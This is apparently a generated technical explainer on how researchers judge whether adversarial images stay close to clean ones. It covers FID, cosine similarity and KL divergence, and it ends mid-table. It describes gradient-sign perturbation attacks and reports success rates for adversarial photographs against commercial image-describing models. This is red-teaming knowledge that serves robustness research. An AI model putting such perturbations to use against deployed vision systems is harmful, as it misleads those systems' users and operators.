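# Comparing adversarial images with clean images: Fréchet Inception Distance, cosine similarity and KL divergence

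## Adversarial images and the different meanings of "close to clean"

An adversarial image is a picture that causes a computer vision model to make an error, although a person still recognizes what it shows. Researchers make such images to find weaknesses in models, to train more robust ones, and sometimes to protect pictures from automated scraping. Many also want to show that their images stay close to clean images, meaning unaltered pictures from the same dataset. They often use three measures, each of which defines "close" differently. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two collections of images. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers, for instance the pixels of two pictures. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

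### From a source image to a wrong answer

The simplest target is a classifier, a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The classifier receives the image as a list of numbers, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The attacker picks a clean image that the classifier labels correctly, called the source image, and adds a small change, called the perturbation, to its numbers.

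Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were the first to report the effect in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same perturbation could also mislead a different network trained on different images.

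Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search to a single step. The attacker computes the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and then the gradient of the loss, which gives for every colour value the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every colour value by the same amount ε:

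x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the source image, x′ the adversarial image, y the correct label, θ the classifier's weights and J the loss. Their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, used an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph showed a panda, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts that the classifier labelled it a gibbon after the change.

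Such a small change works because its effects add up across the inputs. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the products. If the weights have an average size of m, and every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn. This effect increases with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. If m were 0.01, for example, an ε of 0.007 across the photograph's 150,528 values would shift the sum by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum by zero on average because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Two altered images can therefore be equally far from the source image although only one fools the model, so pixel distance alone cannot distinguish the attack from harmless noise.

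Leading commercial models still make such errors in 2026. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models that describe pictures would describe a different, chosen picture. They counted an attack as successful when a judging model scored the two descriptions at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity. When each colour value could change by up to 16 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, the success rate was 36.8% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Against open models, the average success rate fell from 69.0% to 25.4% when the limit dropped from 16 steps to eight.

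### Perturbation budgets

Such an allowance is called a perturbation budget. Attackers usually state it as a limit on an Lp norm of the perturbation δ = x′ − x, where p determines how its size is measured. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes L0 as the number of changed pixels, L1 as the sum of the absolute changes, and L∞ as the largest change anywhere. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 150,528 colour values move up to eight steps up or down at once. Turning a single black pixel white changes its colour values by 255 steps, more than thirty times the limit.

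Budgets are easy to compute and an attack can obey them exactly, but they are poor substitutes for human eyesight. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* says that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of both failures. Rotating a photograph very slightly changes nearly every pixel value, so the norm is large even though hardly anyone can tell. Removing a few important edges changes the picture for a person while the norm stays small. Even the customary budget does not guarantee that people will miss the change. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a set of noise-adding attacks, most of them at 8/255, and people who saw the adversarial image beside its source noticed a difference 62% of the time on average.

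### Attacks without a budget

An unrestricted attack does not limit the pixel-norm distance from a clean image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that plainly showed a bird or a bicycle and that the defending model confidently misclassified as the other. An adversarial image that barely differs from its source can keep the source's correct label, but an arbitrary picture comes with no label, so the contest rules required human judges to agree unanimously on what every submission showed.

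Later attacks mostly went back to altering existing photographs, but in ways that a pixel norm measures poorly. *ColorFool* (2019) recolours regions of an image within the range people find plausible, allowing almost any colour for a wall but not for a face. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) replaces hand-picked rules about sensitive regions with a library of realistic colour distributions. Other attacks use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They encode the photograph in the model's compact internal representation, change that representation slightly and decode the result. These attacks were appealing partly because defenders had become better at resisting small pixel changes, by smoothing images before classification or by training models on adversarial images.

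Repainting a wall in an image produces a change with a large Lp norm whether or not the result looks odd, so attackers needed other evidence that their images looked normal. The obvious way to get it is to ask people, but this is slow. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for such studies, puts the cost of testing one attack at about £215. Its literature review found that many papers on unrestricted attacks did not evaluate image quality at all, and many others relied only on automatic measures.

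### How an image becomes 2,048 numbers

Many of those automatic measures compare images using a feature extractor, a trained network that turns a picture into a much shorter list of numbers called a feature vector. FID uses Inception-v3, a Google network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

When the network processes the photograph of the panda, its early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and later layers combine these into more complex patterns. The deepest convolutional layer, as *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) notes, produces 2,048 feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern occurs in each part of the picture. Averaging each grid gives one number per map, so the photograph is represented by a vector of 2,048 numbers, which might begin 0.31, 0.02, 1.10. None of the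 numbers is negative, because the network sets negative responses to zero before the averaging. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) shows that this matters for FID. The averaging also discards the location of each pattern. FID uses this averaged layer by default, though *Advancing Generative Model Evaluation* (2024) lists earlier layers of 64, 192 or 768 numbers as alternatives. Other networks give different vectors for the same photograph, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels.

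Feature vectors are useful for comparing images because images with similar content tend to have similar vectors. *And Now for Something Completely Different* (2018) mapped designers' uploads by their Inception features, and logos landed near other logos and phone screens near other phone screens. Two photographs of pandas can thus have similar vectors even when almost all their pixels differ. But the feature extractor is also a network, so an attack can mislead it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that if a network's representation places two images that no person can tell apart in different classes, then distance in that representation is a flawed measure of how similar they look.

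### Three questions behind one word

A claim that adversarial images are close to clean ones may answer any of these questions:

- Visible change: can a person see that this image differs from its source image?
- Naturalness: does this image look normal to someone who has never seen the source?
- Set statistics: does the whole collection have the same statistical make-up as a collection of natural images?

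A recoloured photograph can look plainly different from its source and still look believable to most viewers. One of the attacks Liu and colleagues tested applies an Instagram-style colour filter to the whole photograph. It is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker has trained the model to give a chosen wrong label whenever the filter is present. One group of computer science students saw each altered image beside its source and judged whether the two were identical. A second group saw three clean images from the same dataset as a guide and then judged single images as benign or suspicious, and a third group did the same without a guide. The first group caught the filtered pictures 98.6% of the time, while the other two caught them only 33% to 39% of the time. Some of those catches were probably luck, since the second and third groups also flagged about 12% and 24% of unaltered images.

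Set statistics can disagree just as sharply with the other two. Shuffling a thousand clean photographs so that each takes another's place puts a completely different image in every position but leaves the collection unchanged. Conversely, a thousand copies of one natural photograph don't resemble a natural collection, even though every copy looks natural.

Cosine similarity usually compares each adversarial image with its own source image, in pixels or in features, so it relates to visible change. FID compares the whole collection of adversarial images with a reference set of clean ones and gives no value for any single image. KL divergence can be used either way, depending on the distributions chosen. For example, it can compare the spread of brightness values in one image with that in its source, or the spread of some feature across two whole collections. None of the three was designed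 to measure naturalness, which matters most when a viewer has no source image to look at. Researchers who use them to argue that an image looks natural are inferring this from closeness to a source image or a reference set.

### Reporting a distance and enforcing one

It also matters whether researchers measure the distance after the attack or make it part of the attack. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) reports FID for the finished images and takes lower scores as a sign that people are less likely to notice the changes. When the distance is part of the attack, the search for an image that produces a wrong answer only considers those within a set distance of the clean image.

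An Lp budget limits the distance between an adversarial image and its source, but other measures can set that limit instead. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) uses the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, a feature distance that compares a network's rescaled responses to the two images at each layer, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. The attack must find an image that the target model misclassifies within a set LPIPS distance of the source.

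Some attacks do both. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) alter an image step by step and stop as soon as the model's answer is wrong. Each step lowers a loss with four terms: one for fooling the model, one for the squared L2 distance from the source image, one for colour values outside the valid range, and one for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The attack trades these penalties off against each other, whereas a budget sets a hard limit. Akan and colleagues estimate the KL divergence between the adversarial images and their sources only after the attack. A low L2 distance in their results is partly due to the L2 penalty. A low KL divergence is better evidence of closeness because the loss doesn't include it, but it is hardly independent of the L2 penalty, since an image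 that barely changes will score well on almost any measure of similarity.

### A definition with a tolerance in it

Fazlija and colleagues have tried to define exactly what an attack without a budget must achieve. In their account, an adversarial image has to fool the model and still look as natural and unmodified as possible to people. The 2026 revision of their paper formalizes the second requirement in its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. People's overall perception of the adversarial images must be practically equivalent, within a tolerance Δ, to their perception of images from the source distribution, the pool of clean images that the attack started from. People rate the images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the average ratings of the two groups may differ by at most 0.2. The attacker has to demonstrate this equivalence, so a study too small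 to find a difference does not count as showing that there is none.

In terms of the three questions, this is a standard for naturalness, applied to averages. Raters need not see the source of an adversarial image, so an image can meet the standard even if it has visibly changed. ACA, a diffusion attack in the study by Fazlija and colleagues, produces pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, but this would not lower its score in the rating test. An attack can also meet the standard on average while producing a few glaring failures among many convincing images. Even so, the standard is demanding, and all six attacks in the study fell short of it.

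## Computing and reading FID for a set of adversarial images

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed FID for evaluating generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. An earlier measure, the Inception Score, is high when an Inception network labels the generated images confidently and the labels are varied, but its formula doesn't use real images. FID compares the generated images with real ones. Researchers who study attacks have since used FID with adversarial images in place of generated ones.

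### From two sets of images to one number

The calculation has four steps:

1. Resize every image in both sets to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3.
2. Run each image through the network and keep the 2,048 averaged numbers from its last pooling layer.
3. For each set, compute the mean feature vector and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies across the set and how each pair of features varies together.
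4. Combine the two means and the two matrices:

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the adversarial images, and m_w and C_w are those of the reference set. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. In the second term, Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power of ½ is a matrix square root, which gives C C_w when multiplied by itself. The second term is zero when the covariances are equal and positive otherwise.

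A mean and a covariance define one Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, so the formula is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian to each set and computing the square of the Fréchet distance (also known as the Wasserstein-2 distance) between the two. Papers report this squared value as the FID. Heusel and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it assumes the least beyond those two quantities.

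An example with two features instead of 2,048 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the clean features are uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and a variance of 1 each. An attack moves the mean to (0.5, 0) and raises the variance of the first feature to 1.44. The mean term is 0.5² = 0.25. Because the features are uncorrelated, the covariance term reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations, (1.2 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.04. The FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, most of it due to the shift in the mean.

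Resizing needs more care than it usually gets, because it blends neighbouring pixels and can smooth away part of a fine-grained perturbation before the image reaches the network. If an attacker saves the adversarial images as JPEG files and leaves the clean ones uncompressed, the FID will also include the effects of compression. Both sets need the same processing, and so do any two results that a reader wants to compare. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, used different standard versions of the Inception network for different experiments and warns that absolute FID values are meaningful only within one protocol.

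Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They damaged the images in six ways: by adding Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl effect, or scattered black and white pixels, and by swapping some of the faces for unrelated photographs. In every case, FID rose with the strength of the damage. But the mildest noise setting mixed 25% noise into each image, while a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 3% of the brightness range. The tests support using FID to measure easily visible damage, but they don't show how it responds to changes as small as those of a typical pixel attack.

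### Why two clean sets do not score zero

Two separate samples of clean images from the same dataset have a positive FID, called the real–real baseline, rather than the ideal value of zero. This baseline depends heavily on the number of images. The table gives some of Chen's measurements for CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories), ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and Tiny-ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with 200 categories). Not all rows come from the same experimental setup, so small differences between them mean little.

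| Images in each set | Dataset | FID between two clean sets |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | CIFAR-10 | 121.0 |
| 512 | CIFAR-10 | 76.0 |
| 512 | ImageNet | 58.6 |
| 2,000 | CIFAR-10 | 24.3 |
| 2,500 | Tiny-ImageNet | 25.9 |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 1.99 |

The cause is the squaring in the formula. The mean of a finite sample always differs slightly from the true mean, in a random direction. Squaring makes every error positive, so the errors cannot cancel, and the same happens with the covariances. In the two-feature example, if the features were Gaussian, two clean samples of 100 images each would have an average FID of about 0.07, with 0.04 from the means and roughly 0.03 from the covariances. That is almost a quarter of the 0.29 that the attack produced.

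The covariance part grows much faster than the mean part as the number of features rises, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. The problem is worse when a set has fewer images than features. A sample of 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions, so its covariance matrix shows no variation in the other 1,537, and a second sample will miss different directions. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images in each set, the baseline fell from 19.5 to 2.5 when Chen reduced the 2,048 features to the 128 directions of greatest variation.

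For large sets, the baseline falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of images in each set. A researcher can therefore correct for it by computing FID at several sample sizes, plotting the results against 1/N, and extending the straight line to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images. Chong and Forsyth introduced this kind of extrapolation in 2020 under the name FID∞. For Chen's CIFAR-10 baselines, a line through 24.3 at 2,000 images and 1.99 at 25,000 reaches about 0.05 at 1/N = 0, close to the true value of zero. But the same line gives a baseline of over 240 at 200 images, twice what Chen measured, so extrapolating from a few hundred adversarial images is unreliable.

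Many attack papers use only 1,000 or 2,000 images, so readers need the baseline to interpret their results. An FID of 60 between 512 adversarial images and 512 other ImageNet photographs could be almost entirely sampling error, but with 25,000 images in each set it would indicate a large difference.

### Adversarial copies and their own sources

A real–real baseline assumes that the two sets contain different photographs. This assumption fails when an attack alters existing photographs, as many do, and the source images are used as the reference set. If the attack changed nothing, the two sets would be identical and the FID would be zero for any number of images, because both sets would have the same sampling errors. Other clean photographs have different sampling errors, which raise their FID. For instance, 512 altered ImageNet photographs might score 20 against their sources, while 512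 other clean photographs score almost 60 against the same sources. The altered photographs would then seem closer to clean images than clean images are to each other, but only because they show the same scenes as the reference set.

The mathematics sets a ceiling on this kind of score. Pair each adversarial image with its source, and let K be the matrix of covariances between the adversarial features and the source features. The average squared distance between the two feature vectors in a pair is then

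‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2K)

The FID formula has the same form, with (C C_w)^½ in place of K. Its trace is the largest K could have given the two covariances, so FID against the source images cannot exceed the average squared distance by which the attack moved each feature vector. A low score therefore mainly reflects how little each image's features moved, although FID looks like a comparison of whole sets.

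If a paper doesn't name its reference set, readers can't tell whether its FID compares the adversarial images with their own sources or with other photographs. In *Adversarial Example Soups*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) averaged several adversarial versions of each photograph, using ten pixel-level attacks with a budget of 16/255. Averaging made the images less noisy and more effective against unfamiliar models. The paper reports FIDs from about 67 to 137 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but it doesn't name a reference set or give a real–real baseline. If the reference set was the source photographs, a score of 67 is far from the zero that unchanged images would get. If it was other photographs, much of the 67 could be sampling error. Comparisons within the paper are safer because the attacks share one setup. For example, averaging lowered the DIM attack's score from 95.5 to 70.0.

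Researchers who make counterfactual images have the same problem. A counterfactual image is a photograph edited to change a classifier's label, in order to reveal what the classifier relies on. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Egyptian cat that the classifier would label a Persian cat if its fur were longer and fluffier. Unlike most adversarial perturbations, such an edit should be visible and meaningful, but the edited image still shares most of its pixels with the source. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a strong bias in FID towards methods that barely alter the source's pixels.

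Jeanneret and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, proposed a remedy called split FID, or sFID. They divide the source images into two halves, A and B, and edit both to obtain A′ and B′. Then they compare each edited half with the sources of the other half and take the average:

sFID = ½ [FID(A′, B) + FID(B′, A)]

This way, no comparison includes both an edited image and its source. In a test on CelebA faces, the unfinished first versions of their edited images had a low FID, and a comparison with sFID confirmed that the shared sources had biased it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) repeats the procedure ten times and averages the results, so that any single split has less influence. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) avoided the overlap with a single comparison between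 2,048 counterfactual images and 2,048 other images from the test set.

The same method works for adversarial images, but splitting the set raises the sampling error. A set of 1,000 images leaves only 500 in each half, and at that size the FID between two halves of clean ImageNet photographs would probably be close to 60. An sFID of 60 would then be a good result, even though the number looks very poor. FID(A, B), computed between the clean halves, provides the baseline and requires no additional images.

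### Dividing by the real–real baseline

*Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes this baseline in its results. The attack adds water drops to a photograph, as if rain had hit the camera lens, and searches for drops that make a classifier fail. A GAN generates the drops after training on 1,119 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene with and without real drops.

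They randomly split the dataset into two halves, added adversarial drops to the drop-free photographs in the first half, and compared the results with the real raindrop photographs in the second. For the baseline, they compared the real raindrop photographs in the two halves. Over ten random splits, the average FID was 34.03 for the adversarial drops and 33.28 for the real ones, and the ratio of adversarial to real averaged 1.023. The adversarial drops' average FID was only about 0.75 above the baseline, although 34 might look large on its own.

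The ratio also shows how much realism is lost when the attack is made stronger. One setting of the GAN controls how much weight is given to fooling the classifier relative to generating realistic drops. Increasing this setting from 2 to 10 raised the attack success rate, but it also raised the ratio from 1.023 to 1.180.

The design is good because the adversarial images and the real raindrop photographs in the first half show the same scenes and differ only in their drops. But the reference set consists of raindrop photographs, so the score measures how closely artificial drops resemble real ones, not how far the adversarial images are from clean images, which have no drops. The GAN was also trained on the dataset that supplied the reference photographs, which may have made the score more favourable than it would be for photographs from elsewhere.

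Another drawback of the ratio is that it depends on the number of images. A ratio of 1.180 corresponds to about 6 points above a baseline of 33. If much larger sets brought the baseline down to 2, the same 6 points would give a ratio of 4. Reporting the two FIDs along with the ratio, as this paper does, lets readers see both the proportion and the difference.

### Ordinary photographs or natural mistakes

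What a low FID means also depends on the reference set. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) scored several attacks against both ImageNet's validation set of ordinary photographs and ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. A low FID against the validation set suggests that the adversarial images resemble typical photographs, while a low FID against ImageNet-A suggests that they resemble naturally misclassified ones.

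The paper's own attack, NatADiff, generates new pictures with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. It steers each picture towards a mixture of the correct class and a wrong one, so an image of a burger might pick up some features of a banana. One version chooses the wrong class at random, and the other chooses the class whose name is closest in meaning to the correct one. The table compares both versions with three attacks that alter existing photographs: Natural Color Fool (NCF), which recolours them, and DiffAttack and ACA, which use diffusion models. All the attacks used the classifier ResNet-50 to create their images.

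| Images | FID against ImageNet validation | FID against ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| NCF | 69.7 | 85.5 |
| DiffAttack | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 51.4 | 95.9 |

The two reference sets rank the versions of NatADiff in opposite orders. Images made with a wrong class similar to the true one are closer to ordinary photographs, while those made with a random wrong class are closer to photographs that naturally fool classifiers. Collins and colleagues explain that such photographs often combine features of unrelated classes. The diffusion model has difficulty imitating these combinations, and trying to do so can leave visible flaws that take the images further from ordinary photographs.

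The clean photographs score 58.0 against the validation set, so NatADiff's lower score of 51.4 cannot mean that its generated images are more natural than real photographs. Sample size may account for part of the gap, since each NatADiff run produced 2,000 images and the standard set of clean photographs for such tests has 1,000.

The same row contradicts one of the paper's explanations. NCF, DiffAttack and ACA all start from the clean photographs, and Collins and colleagues attribute the three attacks' fairly low scores against ImageNet-A to a low score for those photographs. But the clean photographs score 94.7, well above all three attacks, so the alterations must have brought the images closer to ImageNet-A. FID cannot show whether they did this by reproducing the causes of natural mistakes or by adding distortions that happen to shift the Inception features in the same direction.

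What the images depict also affects these scores. ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a set that spans all 1,000 will be some distance from it regardless of how an attack changes the images.

### Computing the distance class by class

The class-aware Fréchet distance removes such differences in subject matter by comparing the adversarial images of each class with clean images of the same class and then averaging the distances. It can also reveal errors that disappear when all classes are pooled. For example, if a generator of handwritten digits swaps threes and eights, drawing one whenever the user requests the other, the whole set still contains the right mixture of digits. Its FID therefore stays the same, but the distances for those two classes rise sharply.

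Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, applied the measure to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They attacked the training images and used the successful adversarial images, with their correct labels, to train a diffusion model. The model then generated new digits, and the classifier gave 93.6% of them a different label from the one requested. They also trained models on mixtures of clean and adversarial images, and the class-aware distance from clean digits increased steadily with the adversarial share. Digits from the model trained only on adversarial images were about as far from the clean digits as those adversarial images were. The researchers used sets of equal size throughout to avoid sample-size bias.

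They used 128 features from the classifier they had attacked, rather than Inception features, because the digits have a low resolution. The measure is therefore an FD with a digit classifier as the feature extractor, which limits what the increase can show about appearance. An attack that changes a classifier's answer usually changes the features behind that answer too, as Beerens and colleagues point out, so the distance can grow even if the digits look much the same to a person.

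Class-by-class comparison also requires many images per class. Beerens and colleagues generated 100 digits for each class, fewer than the 128 features they used. A set of 1,000 adversarial images spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have just one image per class, which is too few to compute a covariance. For sets of that size, a practical alternative is to pool the classes and choose a reference set with the same mix of classes.

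### Different sets with an FID of zero

Even with a suitable reference set and unlimited images, an FID of zero does not prove that two sets are alike. The formula uses only means and covariances (the first two moments), so FID is zero whenever these match. For example, a single feature might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the clean set, but equal −1 for half of the adversarial images and +1 for the other half. The adversarial set also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is zero, even though values near 0 are the most common in the clean set and absent from the adversarial set.

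Chen gives a short proof that every distribution with a finite mean and covariance and at least some variation has an FID of zero to some different distribution. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one such distribution. If it is Gaussian, a version of the ±1 example works, with values one standard deviation above and below the mean along each independent direction of variation.

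Chen then tested this blind spot on Inception features of CIFAR-10 images, using an artificial set of feature vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones but clustered around two separate centres. With 2,000 vectors in each set, the artificial set had an FID of 24.5, and a second sample of real features had 24.3. With 25,000 vectors, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. Larger samples reduced the sampling error but did not reveal the difference. Extrapolating to infinite sample size does not reveal it either, because both FID values approach zero. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the two sets to estimate how much they would differ by chance, detected the difference in all 20 repetitions with 2,000 vectors per set.

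In a related experiment with 2,500 vectors, Chen adjusted the two-cluster set to match the mean and covariance of the reference sample exactly. Its FID fell to 0.003, while a fresh sample of real features scored 19.5. As with altered copies of the reference photographs, a set that reproduces the sampling errors of its reference gets a lower FID than a fresh sample. The experiments used feature vectors rather than pictures, so they do not show that ordinary attacks produce such matches by accident. An attacker can still aim for them by optimising images to lower FID. R-FID uses an Inception network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, but it also compares only means and covariances, so it cannot distinguish sets whose features match in both.

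FID also does not show whether a set has become more or less varied. In the two-feature example, the attack raised the standard deviation of the first feature from 1 to 1.2. Lowering it to 0.8 would have given the same covariance term and FID of 0.29. On real features, Chen found that shrinking every vector's distance from the mean by 10% even improved FID slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43.

How well FID tracks a growing difference therefore depends on the kind of difference. Chen altered CIFAR-10 features in eight ways and checked how often a strong alteration received a higher FID than a mild one, using 200 images in each set. FID was right 98% to 100% of the time when the alteration moved the mean, made features more correlated or added noise in directions where clean features hardly vary. It was right 45% to 55% of the time, no better than guessing, when the alteration left the mean and covariance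 unchanged. It was right only 27% of the time when the features became less varied, probably because less variation also means less sampling error. So with small sets, an attack that makes its images increasingly alike can appear to bring them closer to the clean ones.

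## Computing and reading cosine similarity, in pixels and in features

If a and b are the lists of numbers that represent an adversarial image and its source image, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

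Dividing by the lengths removes any difference in overall scale. For instance, halving every pixel value visibly darkens a photograph, but its cosine similarity to the original is still exactly 1.

A reported cosine is hard to interpret unless the paper also states:

- whether the numbers are pixels, a frequency spectrum or features
- for features, which network and which layer they come from
- whether the researchers subtracted a mean first, which is known as centring
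- whether the result is an average over all images or the worst case

### Why pixel cosine is almost always high

Suppose a photograph's pixel values run from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Their average square is 0.5² + 0.23² ≈ 0.303. An attack moves every value up or down by 8/255, in directions unrelated to the picture. These changes cancel in the dot product of the two images, but they add (8/255)² ≈ 0.001 to the average square of the adversarial image. The cosine similarity is therefore √(0.303/0.304) ≈ 0.998.

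This score is close to 1, but even two unrelated photographs with the same mean and standard deviation score about 0.83. Pixel values are never negative, so all photographs, treated as vectors, point in broadly the same direction. Subtracting each image's mean removes this shared component and turns the cosine into the ordinary correlation coefficient.

| Images compared | Raw pixel cosine | Centred pixel cosine |
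|---|---|---|
| Source image and adversarial image at 8/255 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.83 | 0 |

Centring makes the scale easier to read, because 0 now means "unrelated", but it doesn't make the measure more sensitive. In both columns, the attack moves the similarity just under 1% of the way from the value for an identical image to the value for an unrelated one. Real photographs are rarely unrelated in this strict sense, since many have a bright sky at the top, so researchers should measure the lower end of the scale on their own dataset.

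Pixel cosine similarity gives little information beyond the L2 distance. For a small perturbation δ unrelated to the source image x, the cosine distance is approximately ‖δ‖² / (2‖x‖²), which is the squared L2 distance divided by a measure of the source's brightness. The same perturbation therefore lowers the similarity more on a darker image. On a night photograph whose pixel mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, a change of 8/255 per pixel would lower the raw cosine to about 0.976.

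Attack papers have nonetheless cited high cosines as evidence that adversarial images are close to the clean ones. *Adaptive Gradient for Adversarial Perturbations Generation* (2019) compared attacks with an L∞ budget of 10 steps on the 0–255 scale and found that the cosine fell as the attacks ran for more iterations. It took its own method's high cosines as a sign that people would find the changes harder to spot. But if every value in the example photograph moved by 10 steps, the raw cosine would still be about 0.997, so competing attacks at this budget may differ only in the third decimal place. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) compared several similarity scores on ten ImageNet photographs and their adversarial versions, and found that cosine similarity was less sensitive to the difference than the others.

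### Cosine between frequency spectra

Separating coarse structure from fine detail before computing the cosine can make it more informative. Any image is a sum of patterns at different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, so they dominate a cosine over the whole image and can hide a mismatch in the fine detail.

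*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) split clean and adversarial images into frequency bands and computed the cosine similarity between them in each band. After the first split, the perturbations appeared mainly in the high-frequency part. After the third, two bands at somewhat lower frequencies had lower similarity than the highest-frequency band. *MANI-Pure* (2025) also found that adversarial images differ from clean ones mainly at high frequencies.

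Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda introduced Frequency Cosine Similarity with their attack IFAP, published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the measure compares the shape of the noise's frequency profile with that of the original image. It therefore compares the perturbation, rather than the adversarial image, with the original. The reasoning is that noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the picture blends into its textures, while ordinary adversarial noise looks grainy.

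As a simplified example, suppose the source image has strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in four bands, from coarse to fine. Noise with equal strength in every band has a cosine of 0.81 to this profile. Noise with strengths of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 has a cosine of 1, and so does noise ten times stronger, which would be as strong as the image itself. Because cosine doesn't depend on scale, a high score shows that the noise's strength is distributed across the bands like the image's, but not that the noise is weak. Readers also need the noise's size, for example as an L2 distance.

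IFAP also shapes its noise to follow the source image's spectrum, so its high score on this measure is partly a result of its design. The university reports that IFAP outperformed earlier attacks in structural and textural similarity to the source. Those results are better evidence because the attack does not directly enforce either kind of similarity.

### Cosine between feature vectors

To compute cosine similarity in features, researchers pass both images through the same network, take each image's feature vector from the same layer and compute the cosine between the two vectors. The result depends on what the network has learned to detect, so it can fall sharply even when the pixels have hardly changed.

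Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack in their 2019 paper *FDA*. The attack tries to disturb a classifier's features at every layer instead of only changing its final answer. They compared it with three versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a perturbation budget. They measured the cosine distance between clean and adversarial features at successive layers of the classifier PNASNet, averaged over 1,000 images. The distance was much larger for FDA than for the PGD attacks, although all of them had the same pixel budget.

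*Supplementary for FDA* reports cosine distances for the vector that enters each network's final classification layer. In Inception-v3, this is the 2,048-number vector that FID uses. The table converts the distances to similarities. Every attack had a budget of 8/255, and the features came from the network under attack.

| Network | PGD, away from the predicted label | PGD, towards the runner-up label | PGD, towards the least likely label | FDA |
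|---|---|---|---|---|
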